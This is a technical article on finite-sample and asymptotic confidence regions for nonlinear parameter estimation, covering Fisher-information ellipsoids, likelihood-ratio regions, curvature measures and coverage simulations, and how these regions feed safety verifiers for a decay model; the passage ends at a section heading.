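# Finite-sample and asymptotic confidence regions for nonlinear parameter estimation, and their use in safety verification

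## What does a confidence region promise?

A confidence region is a set of parameter values, calculated from noisy data, that contains the true values with a probability fixed in advance. For a single parameter, it is usually an interval. Researchers report a confidence region alongside the best-fitting values of a model's parameters, such as a drug's clearance rate or the friction in a robot's joint, because the best fit alone doesn't show how far it may be from the true values.

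When a model is linear in its parameters and the noise is Gaussian, a standard ellipsoid contains the true parameters with the stated probability at every sample size. For nonlinear models, the usual regions reach that probability only as the sample size goes to infinity, while a smaller family of constructions achieves it for any number of observations. The difference matters in safety verification, where the region is the input to a verifier, a program that proves a safety property for every parameter value in a given set.

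### Model, estimate and likelihood

Huang and He (2024), in *Nonlinear Regression Analysis*, write the general model as

yᵢ = f(xᵢ, θ) + εᵢ, for i = 1, …, n.

Here yᵢ is the i-th of n observations, xᵢ is the known condition for that observation, f is a known function, θ is a vector of p unknown parameters, and εᵢ is noise with mean zero and constant variance σ², independent across observations. The model is nonlinear if f is nonlinear in θ. A parabola is therefore a linear model, because it is linear in its coefficients even though it is curved in x. The model is well-specified if some value θ*, the true parameter, reproduces the real process exactly.

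The residuals at a candidate θ are the differences rᵢ(θ) = yᵢ − f(xᵢ, θ). At θ* they equal the noise. Many constructions therefore begin by testing whether the residuals at a candidate look like noise. The least-squares estimate θ̂ minimises the sum of squares S(θ) = Σ rᵢ(θ)². A nonlinear model rarely has a formula for θ̂, so software searches for it step by step.

The likelihood of θ is the probability density that the model with parameter θ assigns to the observed data. For Gaussian noise its logarithm is

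log L(θ) = −S(θ)/(2σ²) − (n/2) log(2πσ²).

Only the first term depends on θ, so the parameter with the highest likelihood is also the one with the smallest sum of squares.

### The decay example

Consider a quantity that decays exponentially from an unknown amplitude A at an unknown rate k. An engineer measures it eight times, at t = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 4:

yᵢ = A exp(−k tᵢ) + εᵢ.

The true values are A = 1 and k = 0.5, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1. The true curve falls from 0.78 at the first measurement to 0.14 at the last, where the noise is almost as large as the signal. The model is called separable because it is linear in A and nonlinear in k. *Non-Asymptotic Confidence Regions for Separable Nonlinear Models* (Szentpéteri, Kovács and Csáji, 2026) studies this class of models.

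Safety requires the quantity to be at most 0.2 at time 6, or A exp(−6k) ≤ 0.2. The true value at that time is about 0.05, so the system is safe by a wide margin. The engineer does not know this and cannot observe it directly, because the last measurement is taken two time units earlier. A curve with A = 0.7 and k = 0.2 differs from the true one by less than 0.18 at all eight measurement times, which is under two standard deviations of the noise. But its value at time 6 is 0.21, which violates the requirement.

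### Coverage and confidence level

Let Cₙ be a region calculated from n observations, and let δ be the permitted probability of failure. The coverage at θ is P_θ(θ ∈ Cₙ), the probability that the region contains θ when θ is the true parameter. The region varies from one data set to the next, while the parameter is fixed. To estimate the coverage at A = 1, k = 0.5 by simulation, one would draw eight new noise values, build the region from the resulting data, repeat this many thousands of times, and calculate the fraction of regions that contain (1, 0.5).

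At another true value, say a weak signal that decays quickly, the same recipe may have a different coverage. Since nobody knows which value is true, the figure that counts is the lowest one:

confidence level = inf over θ of P_θ(θ ∈ Cₙ).

If the model leaves other things open, such as the shape of the noise distribution, the infimum runs over those too. Neyman (1937) already required this when he set out the theory in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*: the stated probability must hold whatever the values of all the parameters. He compared the statistician to the organiser of a game of chance in which the bank has the same chance of winning whatever the gambler bets on. Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, give the practical reason that a researcher typically does not know every aspect of the model. They also treat models in which every bounded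 region has level zero.

### Three kinds of validity

A region with nominal level 1 − δ can be valid in three senses, which Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2025), in *Can we have it all?*, set side by side:

- Pointwise asymptotic validity: for every θ, lim inf (n → ∞) P_θ(θ ∈ Cₙ) ≥ 1 − δ.
- Uniform asymptotic validity: lim inf (n → ∞) inf over θ of P_θ(θ ∈ Cₙ) ≥ 1 − δ.
- Finite-sample validity: for every n and every θ, P_θ(θ ∈ Cₙ) ≥ 1 − δ.

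Under pointwise validity, for each θ and any small tolerance ε, there is a sample size N beyond which the coverage at θ exceeds 1 − δ − ε. This N may depend on θ, whereas under uniform validity the same N works for every θ. A finite-sample guarantee means the coverage is at least 1 − δ for every θ and every sample size.

Suppose, as an artificial example, that a region for the decay model has coverage 95% when n ≥ 1/A² and 50% otherwise, where the amplitude A can be any positive number. For any fixed A, the coverage is 95% once n is large enough (100 observations for A = 0.1, 10,000 for A = 0.01), so the region is pointwise valid. But at every n, amplitudes below 1/√n have coverage 50%, so the confidence level is 50% however large the sample.

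Romano and Shaikh (2012) note in *On the uniform asymptotic validity of subsampling and the bootstrap* that if a region is valid only pointwise, there is a fixed shortfall ε > 0 and a sequence of true distributions, one for each n, under which coverage falls below 1 − δ − ε for infinitely many n. They conclude that inferences from such regions may be very misleading in finite samples.

According to *Testing Sign Agreement* (2026), the distinction between pointwise and uniform validity is largely technical in many econometric applications, because reasonable extra assumptions often turn the first into the second. It becomes serious when the limiting distribution of the test statistic jumps as the parameter changes. The decay model has this problem at A = 0, where the curve is flat for every k and the data carry no information about k.

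Finite-sample validity implies uniform validity, which implies pointwise validity, but neither converse holds in general. Derumigny and colleagues prove a partial converse to the first implication. If a region is uniformly valid with failure probability δ, then for any slightly larger δ′ > δ there is a sample size n* from which its lowest coverage is at least 1 − δ′. Reporting this region when n ≥ n*, and the entire parameter space when n is smaller, gives a procedure that is valid at every n with failure probability δ′. But the proof establishes only that n* exists, and an engineer with eight observations needs its value. If n* is 500, the guaranteed region at n = 8 is the entire parameter space, which is useless.

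The whole parameter space counts as a valid confidence set, because validity only requires coverage of at least 1 − δ. *On the Precise Asymptotics of Universal Inference* (2025) notes that extremely conservative sets satisfy this definition trivially, and that their excess coverage often goes unnoticed. Exactness requires coverage equal to 1 − δ, either in the limit or at every n. In some models, validity and exactness conflict. Derumigny and colleagues show that when a coin's unknown probability of heads can be anywhere strictly between 0 and 1, no confidence set for it can be valid at every n and also become exact, uniformly over all coins, as n grows.

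### Two meanings of "exact"

The word "exact" has a second use in this literature. Szentpéteri and colleagues use it to mean that coverage equals the nominal level at every sample size n. They prove this for separable models whose noise keeps the same distribution under known transformations, such as flipping the signs of its values. They also write that the usual asymptotic ellipsoids provide "a false sense of security" when the sample is finite.

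Arutjunjan, Schäfer and Kreutz (2022), in *Constructing Exact Confidence Regions on Parameter Manifolds of Non-Linear Models*, use "exact" differently, to describe a region's shape. Their method traces a likelihood contour by solving differential equations, without simplifying assumptions about its shape, whereas an ellipsoid would only approximate it. The contour's confidence level still comes from Wilks' theorem, a large-sample result. They note that when the sample is small, the shapes are still right but the level assigned to each contour may not be. Huang and He report that regions of the form S(θ) ≤ c·S(θ̂), with c a constant above 1, are also often called "exact", although their coverage is generally unknown.

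### Building a region from tests

Nearly every region with a proven level comes from test inversion. For each candidate θ, we test the hypothesis that θ is the true parameter, using a test that rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most δ. The region is the set of all candidates that the test does not reject.

The region misses the true parameter θ* only if the test of θ* rejects, which happens with probability at most δ. This proves coverage, and *Confidence Sets and Hypothesis Testing in a Likelihood-Free Inference Setting* (2020) traces the argument to Neyman. The procedure runs infinitely many tests but needs no correction for multiple testing, because only the test of θ* can cause a miss.

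*Optimization-based frequentist confidence intervals for functionals in constrained inverse problems* (2023) describes the same idea geometrically. Among all pairs (y, θ) of a data set and a parameter, some count as compatible. The slice of this compatible set at a fixed θ is the acceptance region of a test, meaning the data sets for which the test does not reject θ, and the slice at a fixed y is the confidence region for that data set. So any rule for constructing regions with coverage 1 − δ is also a family of tests with error at most δ, and vice versa.

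In the decay example, the inversion is simple if the engineer knows that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1. At the true parameter θ*, S(θ*)/0.01 is a sum of eight squared standard normal variables, so it has a chi-square distribution with eight degrees of freedom, whose 95% point is 15.5. The test therefore rejects θ when S(θ) exceeds 0.155, and the region consists of all pairs (A, k) with S(A, k) ≤ 0.155. Its coverage is exactly 95% at n = 8, for every A and k. The region contains the unsafe pair A = 0.7, k = 0.2 in slightly under a quarter of data sets.

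That calculation does not require a large sample, but it relies heavily on assumptions about the noise. If those assumptions are wrong, the region may not have its stated coverage. If the test's error guarantee is only asymptotic, the region's coverage guarantee is only asymptotic too.

### What 95% means once the data are in

The true (A, k) is a constant, and once the engineer has taken the eight measurements and drawn the region, the region is fixed too. It either contains (A, k) or does not, so we can't say that it does with probability 95%. Neyman considered whether the stated probability applies to the particular interval in hand, and wrote that the answer was "obviously in the negative".

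Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, illustrate the gap with a deliberately silly procedure for estimating the mean of a continuous population from two observations. It returns all real numbers if the first observation is larger, and the empty set otherwise. Its coverage is exactly 50%, yet anyone who sees the result knows for certain whether it contains the mean.

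The chi-square region for the decay curve has a milder form of the same problem. In about one data set in sixty, even the best-fitting curve has a sum of squares above 0.155, so the region is empty and the engineer knows that it does not contain the true parameter. Arutjunjan and colleagues add a condition to the usual definition that every parameter inside the region must fit the data better than any parameter outside it. An empty region still satisfies this condition trivially, and coverage is still not a probability about the parameter.

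Getting such a probability requires a prior distribution, an assumption about which parameter values were plausible beforehand, and the result is a Bayesian credible region. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, makes this point and adds that the 95% refers to the long-run frequency only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, finds the misreading in every population that researchers have examined, including highly experienced and educated people.

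The confidence level is a property of the procedure. Neyman observed that the repetitions need not concern the same problem. If a statistician works on many different estimation problems, each with its own model, and every interval has a 99% probability of being correct, about 99% of the resulting statements will be true. On this view, the user decides to act as if the parameter were in the region, rather than coming to believe that it is, as an engineer does when passing a region to a verifier.

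### Why a verifier depends on the region

Reachability analysis, a common verification technique, calculates a set enclosing every state that a system can reach from its possible starting states. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) states that a system is proven safe if this set does not intersect any unsafe region. When some parameters are uncertain, the calculation has to cover all their permitted values.

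The range of permitted values is a premise of the proof. *Active Sampling for Constrained Simulation-based Verification of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2017), for instance, assumes that the unknown parameters lie in a known, bounded set. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) notes that methods that start from a noise bound depend on it in a similar way. In practice, users choose that bound from data or engineering judgement, and the guarantee holds only if the bound covers every noise value that occurs.

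For the decay curve, the verifier must prove that A exp(−6k) ≤ 0.2 for every pair in the region. If the real system is safe but the region includes the pair A = 0.7, k = 0.2, the proof fails, and the engineer has to collect more data or find a smaller valid region. A more dangerous error can arise when A = 0.7 and k = 0.2 are the true values. If the region misses this pair and contains only safe ones, the proof succeeds and the verifier issues a false certificate for an unsafe system. This can happen only when the region misses the true pair, so the probability of a false certificate is at most one minus the coverage at that pair. The engineer does not know the true pair and has only eight measurements, and so needs a lower bound on the coverage that holds for all pairs at n = 8, which pointwise asymptotic validity does not give.

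## How are Fisher-information ellipsoids and likelihood-ratio regions built, and why are they only asymptotic?

Most fitting software reports one of two regions. The Fisher-information ellipsoid is built by approximating the nonlinear model as linear near the best fit. The likelihood-ratio region uses the nonlinear model itself and relies on the linear approximation only to choose a threshold. The two regions coincide when the model is linear and the noise is Gaussian.

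### The linear case

In a linear model the vector of n predictions is Xθ, where X is a fixed n × p matrix of full rank. The least-squares estimate has a formula:

θ̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = θ* + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε.

If the noise ε is Gaussian, θ̂ is Gaussian too, with mean θ* and covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, at every n. The sum of squares is an exact quadratic function of θ:

S(θ) − S(θ̂) = (θ − θ̂)ᵀXᵀX(θ − θ̂).

At θ = θ*, this is the squared length of Pε, where P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ projects the noise onto the p-dimensional space of possible predictions. The projected noise has p independent Gaussian components, so its squared length divided by σ² has a chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom. Let c be the 1 − δ point of that distribution. Then the ellipsoid

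(θ − θ̂)ᵀXᵀX(θ − θ̂) ≤ σ²c

contains θ* with probability exactly 1 − δ, whatever n and θ* are. The set of all θ with S(θ) − S(θ̂) ≤ σ²c is the same ellipsoid.

If σ is unknown, s² = S(θ̂)/(n − p) estimates σ². In the linear model, s² is independent of θ̂, so the threshold p·s²·F gives exact coverage, where F is the 1 − δ point of the F distribution with p and n − p degrees of freedom. The region is larger than when σ is known. With p = 2, n = 8 and δ = 0.05, the multiplier of the variance rises from 5.99 to 10.3.

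### Deriving the ellipsoid for a nonlinear model

For a nonlinear model, let J(θ) be the n × p matrix of derivatives ∂f(xᵢ, θ)/∂θⱼ. It replaces X but, unlike X, depends on θ.

The derivation starts from the score, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the parameters. For Gaussian noise the score is J(θ)ᵀr(θ)/σ², and it is zero at θ̂ if θ̂ lies in the interior of the parameter space. A Taylor expansion around θ* then gives

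0 = Jᵀε − (JᵀJ − Σ εᵢGᵢ)(θ̂ − θ*) + remainder,

where J is taken at θ* and Gᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of f(xᵢ, θ). Without the sum and the remainder, this becomes

θ̂ − θ* ≈ (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀε,

which is the linear formula with J in place of X. This is the first use of n → ∞. JᵀJ grows in proportion to n, while Σ εᵢGᵢ, whose terms have mean zero, grows only like √n. The remainder is negligible only once θ̂ is close to θ*. Gallant (1982), in *Nonlinear Statistical Models*, writes the relation as an equation whose error term shrinks faster than 1/√n, and obtains the usual approximation by ignoring that term.

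Jᵀε is exactly Gaussian if the noise is. For other noise with finite variance, the central limit theorem makes it approximately Gaussian, which is the second step that relies on n → ∞. The covariance of θ̂ is then approximately σ²(JᵀJ)⁻¹. Its inverse, JᵀJ/σ², is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves on average at the true parameter.

Nobody knows J(θ*), so software substitutes Ĵ = J(θ̂). This third step also needs θ̂ to be close to θ*. The result is the ellipsoid

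(θ − θ̂)ᵀĴᵀĴ(θ − θ̂) ≤ σ²c.

When σ is unknown, p·s²·F replaces σ²c. This is the fourth step that relies on the asymptotic limit, because the F distribution requires s² to be independent of θ̂ and to have its usual chi-square distribution. In a curved model, neither condition is generally guaranteed at finite n.

### Deriving the likelihood-ratio region

Wilks' theorem says that twice the gap between the maximum log-likelihood and the log-likelihood at the true parameter,

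2[log L(θ̂) − log L(θ*)],

tends to a chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom as n → ∞. For Gaussian noise with known σ, this quantity equals [S(θ*) − S(θ̂)]/σ². The region is therefore the set of all θ with

S(θ) − S(θ̂) ≤ σ²c.

For two parameters at the 95% level, it contains every θ whose likelihood is at least one twentieth of the maximum.

The theorem follows from the same expansion. The first-order term of the log-likelihood vanishes around θ̂, which leaves S(θ*) − S(θ̂) ≈ (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀJᵀJ(θ̂ − θ*). Substituting the approximate formula for θ̂ − θ* turns the right-hand side into the squared length of Pε, as in the linear model. So we need n → ∞ only to justify the value of c.

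For unknown σ, Huang and He give the form

S(θ) ≤ S(θ̂)[1 + pF/(n − p)].

They note that this region and the ellipsoid agree asymptotically but may differ greatly at finite n, and that a large difference is a sign that the linear approximation is poor. An ellipsoid is one bounded piece, whereas a likelihood with several peaks can produce a region in several pieces. Arutjunjan and colleagues observe that statisticians disagree about whether such a region is reasonable, and that one can keep only the piece containing the best fit. Dropping the other pieces can lower the coverage but cannot raise it.

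### The conditions behind the limit

Besides independent, identically distributed noise with mean zero and finite variance, the argument needs several conditions, most of which Gallant spells out:

- The true parameter lies in the interior of the parameter space, not on its boundary.
- The function f has continuous first and second derivatives in θ.
- The measurement conditions xᵢ settle into a stable pattern as n grows, for instance by repeating a fixed set of points.
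- The parameter is identifiable: in the limit, the average squared difference between the predictions at θ and at θ* is zero only when θ = θ*.
- The limit of JᵀJ/n is an invertible matrix.

Gallant admits that the last two conditions are tedious to check and that few people would bother, but says violations are often easy to spot. His example contains a term θ₄ exp(θ₃x), and both conditions fail when θ₃ or θ₄ is zero. In the decay model, they fail when A = 0.

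The condition on the measurement pattern also matters in the decay example. Suppose the engineer keeps measuring every half unit of time after t = 4. The number of observations goes to infinity, but the later ones are almost pure noise, so the standard error of k implied by the Fisher information falls only from 0.099 to 0.081, however long the series becomes. The limit in the theorems corresponds to repeating the measurements at t = 0.5 to 4, which shrinks the standard errors to zero.

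### Both regions for the decay curve

To compare the two constructions, take a data set whose eight values happen to lie exactly on the true curve, so that the best fit is A = 1, k = 0.5, and let σ = 0.1 be known. The columns of J are exp(−kt) and −At exp(−kt), which gives

JᵀJ = [1.513, −1.810; −1.810, 3.187],

with a semicolon between the rows. Inverting this matrix and multiplying by σ² = 0.01 gives standard errors of 0.14 for A and 0.10 for k, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation is high because a higher starting amplitude and a faster decay partly cancel in the data. The 95% threshold is 5.99 × 0.01 = 0.060, so the ellipse is

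1.513(A − 1)² − 3.620(A − 1)(k − 0.5) + 3.187(k − 0.5)² ≤ 0.060.

The safety requirement concerns A exp(−6k). Near the best fit this quantity changes fastest, relative to the ellipse, towards two opposite tips, one with slow decay and one with fast decay. At both tips the quadratic formula predicts that the sum of squares rises by 0.060. The actual rises are different:

| Tip of the ellipse | A | k | Actual rise in S | A exp(−6k) |
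|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decay | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.079 | 0.156 |
| Fast decay | 1.25 | 0.74 | 0.044 | 0.015 |

The ellipse covers values of k from 0.26 to 0.74, while the likelihood-ratio region covers 0.28 to 0.79. The ellipse extends too far on the slow side, where its tip fits the data too badly to belong to the likelihood-ratio region. On the fast side it stops too soon, and its tip lies well inside that region.

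The highest value of A exp(−6k) is about 0.156 in the ellipse and 0.137 in the likelihood-ratio region, so a verifier could use either to prove that the limit of 0.2 holds. The finite-sample region S(θ) ≤ 0.155 would not allow the proof for this data set, because it contains the unsafe pair A = 0.7, k = 0.2, whose sum of squares is 0.142. That region uses all eight dimensions of the noise, whereas the likelihood-ratio region measures the fit relative to the best curve and uses only two. The smaller regions give the correct answer for these data, but their reliability over repeated data sets depends on their coverage at n = 8, which the derivation does not provide.

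Linearising the safety quantity as well would introduce another error. Replacing A exp(−6k) by its tangent at the best fit gives a maximum over the ellipse of 0.109, well below the true maximum of 0.156. In *Is the Linear Threshold Good Enough?* (2026), curvature diagnostics for the parameters assess whether linear inference is reliable, but a separate measure is needed for how far curvature shifts a threshold.

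### Curvature of the model and curvature of the parameters

The errors have a geometric explanation. The n observations can be treated as one point in n-dimensional space. As θ varies, the vector of predictions traces a p-dimensional surface in that space, and S(θ) is the squared distance from the data to the prediction for θ. The best fit is the point on the surface nearest the data. The likelihood-ratio region is the set of θ whose predictions lie inside a ball centered on the data.

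The ellipsoid comes from replacing this surface with its tangent plane at θ̂ and assuming that equal steps in the parameters correspond to equal, straight steps on the plane. Huang and He call these the planar assumption and the uniform coordinate assumption. *Relative Curvature Measures of Nonlinearity* (Bates and Watts, 1980) introduced a separate measure for the failure of each assumption.

For a direction v in parameter space, let a(v) = Σ vⱼvₖ ∂²η/∂θⱼ∂θₖ, where η(θ) is the vector of predictions. This is the acceleration of the predictions as θ moves along v at constant speed. With P = J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ, the two curvatures are

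intrinsic: |(I − P)a(v)| / (vᵀJᵀJv),

parameter-effects: |P a(v)| / (vᵀJᵀJv).

The intrinsic part is perpendicular to the surface and measures how the surface bends. The parameter-effects part lies within the tangent plane and measures how the parameters' grid lines stretch, bunch up or turn. Transtrum, Machta and Sethna (2010), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Least Squares*, illustrate the parameter-effects part with a flat plane, where replacing the two coordinates by their squares makes the grid uneven but leaves the plane flat. They prefer the name "extrinsic" for what Bates and Watts call intrinsic, because in differential geometry "intrinsic" means curvature that can be detected without leaving the surface.

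In the decay model, changing A at a fixed k moves the predictions along a straight line through the origin, so the surface of predictions is part of a cone. Like a rolled sheet of paper, a cone bends in the surrounding space but has no curvature measurable from within. Pazman (1992), in *A Classification of Nonlinear Regression Models and Parameter Confidence Regions*, states that models without such curvature always have a parametrisation with constant Fisher information, which makes the parameter-effects curvature zero. The cone still bends under every parametrisation.

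To judge whether a curvature is large, one multiplies it by the radius of the confidence region in data space, here 0.1 × √5.99 = 0.245. For the decay curve, the root mean square of this product over all directions is 0.15 for the intrinsic curvature and 0.33 for the parameter-effects curvature. The R documentation for *rms.curv*, a function that calculates these measures, mentions 0.3 as a suggested limit, which only the parameter-effects curvature exceeds. Bates and Watts also found the intrinsic curvature to be the smaller of the two in all 24 published data sets they examined. Cook and Goldberg (1986), in *Curvatures for Parameter Subsets in Nonlinear Regression*, extended the measures to single parameters, because the linear approximation can be adequate for one parameter and poor for another.

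Both regions become accurate as n grows because the scaled curvatures shrink. If the engineer takes each of the eight measurements m times, the curvatures fall by a factor of √m, because the noise then covers a smaller and therefore flatter part of the surface. The curvatures are also proportional to 1/A, because a cone bends more sharply near its tip. A signal with a tenth of the amplitude needs a hundred times as many repetitions to reach the same curvatures, so no single m is enough for every amplitude.

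### Changing the parameters

The ellipsoid depends on how the user parameterizes the model. Suppose the engineer wants a 95% interval for k alone. The standard error gives 0.5 ± 1.96 × 0.099, or 0.31 to 0.69. A colleague describes the same decay by its half-life, h = ln 2/k. The estimate of h is 1.39 with standard error 0.27, so its interval runs from 0.85 to 1.92. Converted back to decay rates, this is 0.36 to 0.82. The data and the model are the same, but only the first interval contains k = 0.33.

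A likelihood-ratio region contains the same curves whichever parameters are used, because S depends only on the predicted curve, and relabelling the curve does not change its distance from the data. From this, Pazman concludes that if a model becomes linear after a change of parameters and the original observations have Gaussian noise, the likelihood-ratio region is exact even in the old parameters, while the ellipsoid is not and its true coverage can be lower than its stated confidence level. This result does not cover transforming the observations themselves, such as taking logarithms of the decay data, because that changes the noise.

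In a later chapter of *Nonlinear Statistical Models* (1985), Gallant suggests, as an intuitive argument, that some reparametrisation may remove most of the parameter-effects curvature, and that the likelihood ratio behaves as if this reparametrisation had already been applied, so only intrinsic curvature can affect it. He calls the argument speculative but still advises using the likelihood ratio for inference. Reparametrising to improve the ellipsoid tends to defeat its purpose, because the new ellipsoid describes parameters the user may not care about.

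The SAS manual *Measures of Nonlinearity and Diagnostics* gives a different reason to reparametrise. A standard approximation to the bias of the least-squares estimate depends only on the parameter-effects part, so a better parametrisation can reduce that bias.

### Beale's correction

The intrinsic part still affects the likelihood-ratio threshold. *Confidence Regions in Non-Linear Estimation* (Beale, 1960) proposed a correction to this threshold by comparing the likelihood-ratio region with one that has exact coverage for Gaussian noise.

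The exact region comes from projecting the residuals at each candidate θ onto the tangent plane at that same θ, and keeping θ if

|P(θ)r(θ)|² ≤ σ²c.

At the true parameter θ*, the residuals equal the noise and P(θ*) is a fixed projection, so the left-hand side divided by σ² has exactly a chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom. The derivation uses no Taylor expansion, and the result holds at every n for which J has full rank. When σ is unknown, a version with an F threshold applies.

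Nevertheless, Pazman reports that this region is not recommended. The projected residual P(θ)r(θ) is zero wherever the derivative of S is zero, including at any local maximum or saddle point of S, so the region can include separate pieces where the curve fits the data very badly. Beale preferred the likelihood-ratio region to every exact region then known, for models that are only moderately nonlinear.

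He measured how closely the contours of the two regions coincide, and used the result to modify the likelihood-ratio region so that it would not imply more precision than the data support. As Pazman describes it, the correction multiplies the threshold σ²c by a term that depends on the intrinsic curvature. For the decay curve, this raises the cut-off somewhat above 0.060. Using the half-life instead of k as the parameter would not change the correction.

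Gallant identifies a weakness in the correction. The likelihood-ratio region is accurate if the contours coincide with those of an exact region, but it may also be accurate when they do not. A large value of Beale's measure therefore does not prove that the original threshold is wrong, and Gallant cites simulations in which correcting the threshold made the results worse. In the 1975 case study *Non-linearity measures*, Linssen recalls that Guttman and Meeter had found the measures unreliable in some severely nonlinear cases, which are the cases where users most need them.

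In *Accounting for Intrinsic Nonlinearity in Nonlinear Regression Parameter Inference Regions*, Hamilton, Watts and Bates (1982) instead change the region's shape. They approximate the surface by a quadratic function, which turns a sphere on the tangent plane into an ellipsoid, and then map that ellipsoid back into parameter space. This accounts for some of the bending that a flat approximation misses, but third and higher derivatives still cause errors.

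### Profile likelihood and higher-order corrections

The profile likelihood gives an interval for a single parameter. For each decay rate k, we fit the amplitude and record the minimum sum of squares. The 95% interval contains every k for which this minimum exceeds S(θ̂) by at most 3.84σ². The value 3.84 comes from the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and is still a large-sample approximation. For the decay data above, the interval is 0.32 to 0.72, and building it for the half-life instead gives the same set of decay rates. Fischer and Lewis (2021), in *A robust and efficient algorithm to find profile likelihood confidence intervals*, describe the ellipsoid's interval as the result of replacing the profile with a quadratic. The exact profile is usually more accurate, but it needs a new optimisation for each value tried, and the search can fail if the likelihood has local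 peaks or sudden jumps. Their method also applies to functions of the parameters, such as the predicted value at time 6. If arbitrarily large values of a parameter stay within the threshold, the interval is infinite.

Higher-order corrections aim to make this threshold more accurate. Brazzale and Davison (2008), in *Accurate Parametric Inference for Small Samples*, start from the likelihood root r, the signed square root of twice the drop in the profile log-likelihood. Its distribution differs from a standard normal by an error of order n^(−1/2). The modified root

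r* = r + (1/r) log(q/r),

where q is a second statistic computed from the fitted model, reduces the error to order n^(−3/2) for continuous data. For several parameters at once, Skovgaard's adjusted likelihood-ratio statistic serves the same purpose and behaves much better than the ordinary one in small samples. Tang and Reid (2020), in *Modified likelihood root in high dimensions*, study what happens when the number of other unknown parameters grows with n, and find that correcting for those parameters then matters more than correcting for non-normality. An alternative is to replace the chi-square threshold by a simulated one, as bootstrap methods do.

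An error of order n^(−3/2) is at most K/n^(3/2) for large n, with a constant K that depends on the model and may depend on the true parameter. At n = 8, n^(−3/2) is about 0.04, but without a value for K this gives no lower bound on the coverage.

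## How often do the asymptotic regions miss the true parameters?

The theory gives no usable error bound for a particular n, so researchers measure coverage by simulating data sets from parameter values they choose. Boggs and Donaldson (1989), in *The Computation and Use of the Asymptotic Covariance Matrix*, point out that there is almost no other way to measure it, since the true values behind real data are generally unknown. If the coverage is c, the fraction of M simulated data sets whose regions contain the true parameters has a standard error of √(c(1 − c)/M). For c = 0.95, this is about one percentage point with 500 data sets and a tenth of a point with 50,000.

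Donaldson and Schnabel (1987), in *Computational Experience with Confidence Regions and Confidence Intervals for Nonlinear Least Squares*, compared five methods on a collection of models and data sets. Three were Fisher-information ellipsoids that differed in how they estimated the covariance matrix. The fourth was the likelihood-ratio region, and the fifth was the "lack-of-fit" region, the exact region built from projected residuals that Beale used as his benchmark. The likelihood-ratio and lack-of-fit regions were reliable, but the ellipsoids were often far too small. Boggs and Donaldson report that the ellipsoids' coverage was frequently less than 80% of the nominal figure, which for a 95% region means below 76%. Intervals for single parameters usually had reasonable coverage, although some also fell well short.

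### Joint regions and single-parameter intervals

Boggs and Donaldson ran a smaller study on models in which both the measurement conditions xᵢ and the observations yᵢ contain errors. They generated 500 data sets with Gaussian noise for each of four models and gave the software the correct ratio between the two kinds of error. The table shows the observed coverage for the parameters of each curve at a nominal level of 95%.

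| Quantity modelled | n | Parameters | Joint ellipsoid | Single-parameter intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of sound in sandstone | 12 | 3 | 93.8% | 93.8–94.6% |
| Conductance of a thermistor | 16 | 3 | 93.4% | 95.2% |
| Pressure of saturated steam | 14 | 3 | 90.8% | 94.0–95.0% |
| Detection of a faint visual signal | 9 | 4 | 48.2% | 90.2–99.8% |

In the visual-signal model, the four intervals missed their parameters in 5.0%, 0.2%, 4.2% and 9.8% of the data sets. These rates add up to 19.2%, so all four intervals were correct in at least 80.8% of the data sets. The ellipsoid computed from the same covariance matrix contained the true parameters in fewer than half of them.

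The reason is that a point lies inside the ellipsoid only if every linear combination of the parameters, such as θ₁ − 3θ₂, is within √(pF) standard errors of its estimate, where F is the threshold from the F distribution. With four parameters and nine observations, this limit is 4.6 standard errors, compared with 2.6 for a single-parameter interval. The ellipsoid is therefore wider in every direction, but one badly approximated combination is enough to make it miss the true parameters, whereas an interval for θ₁ depends only on θ₁.

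Strongly correlated estimates make such failures more likely, because the ellipsoid is then long and thin. *A Note on Parameter-Effects Curvature* (Cook and Witmer, 1984) studies a simple model that shows how this happens. The model has two groups of measurements, and its parameters are the mean of the first group and the ratio of the second mean to the first. Suppose the first mean is 62, the ratio is 32, and each sample mean has a standard error of 1. If the first mean is estimated too high by 2, the ratio is estimated too low by about 1, because the data determine the product of the two parameters quite precisely. The pairs that fit the data therefore lie along a narrow curved strip, while the long axis of the ellipse is straight. Where the first mean is off by two standard errors, the axis misses the strip by about two standard errors of the second mean. Numerical integration gives a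 coverage of about 89% for the 95% ellipse and about 95% for the interval for the ratio. The likelihood-ratio region follows the curve, and its coverage in this model is exactly 95%.

This matters for verification because a safety property usually depends on several parameters. For the decay curve, the relevant quantity A exp(−6k) depends on both A and k, and accurate separate intervals for them don't guarantee an accurate ellipse for the pair.

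If the measurement conditions xᵢ also contain errors, the user must supply the ratio of the noise in y to the noise in x to fit the model. When Boggs and Donaldson gave the software half the correct ratio in the sandstone model, the ellipsoid's coverage fell from 93.8% to 85.0%, and at a tenth of the correct ratio it was 42.8%. Regions that also cover the true values of the xᵢ were more sensitive to a wrong ratio. In the thermistor model, their coverage fell from 96.2% to 28.0% when the assumed ratio was twice the correct one. Boggs and Rogers (1989) therefore warn in *Orthogonal Distance Regression* that regions may fail unless the user knows the ratio to within a factor of two. Collecting more observations does not solve the problem for the xᵢ, because each observation adds another unknown true value. The asymptotic theory for these models instead relies on the noise becoming small.

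### How much better is the likelihood-ratio region?

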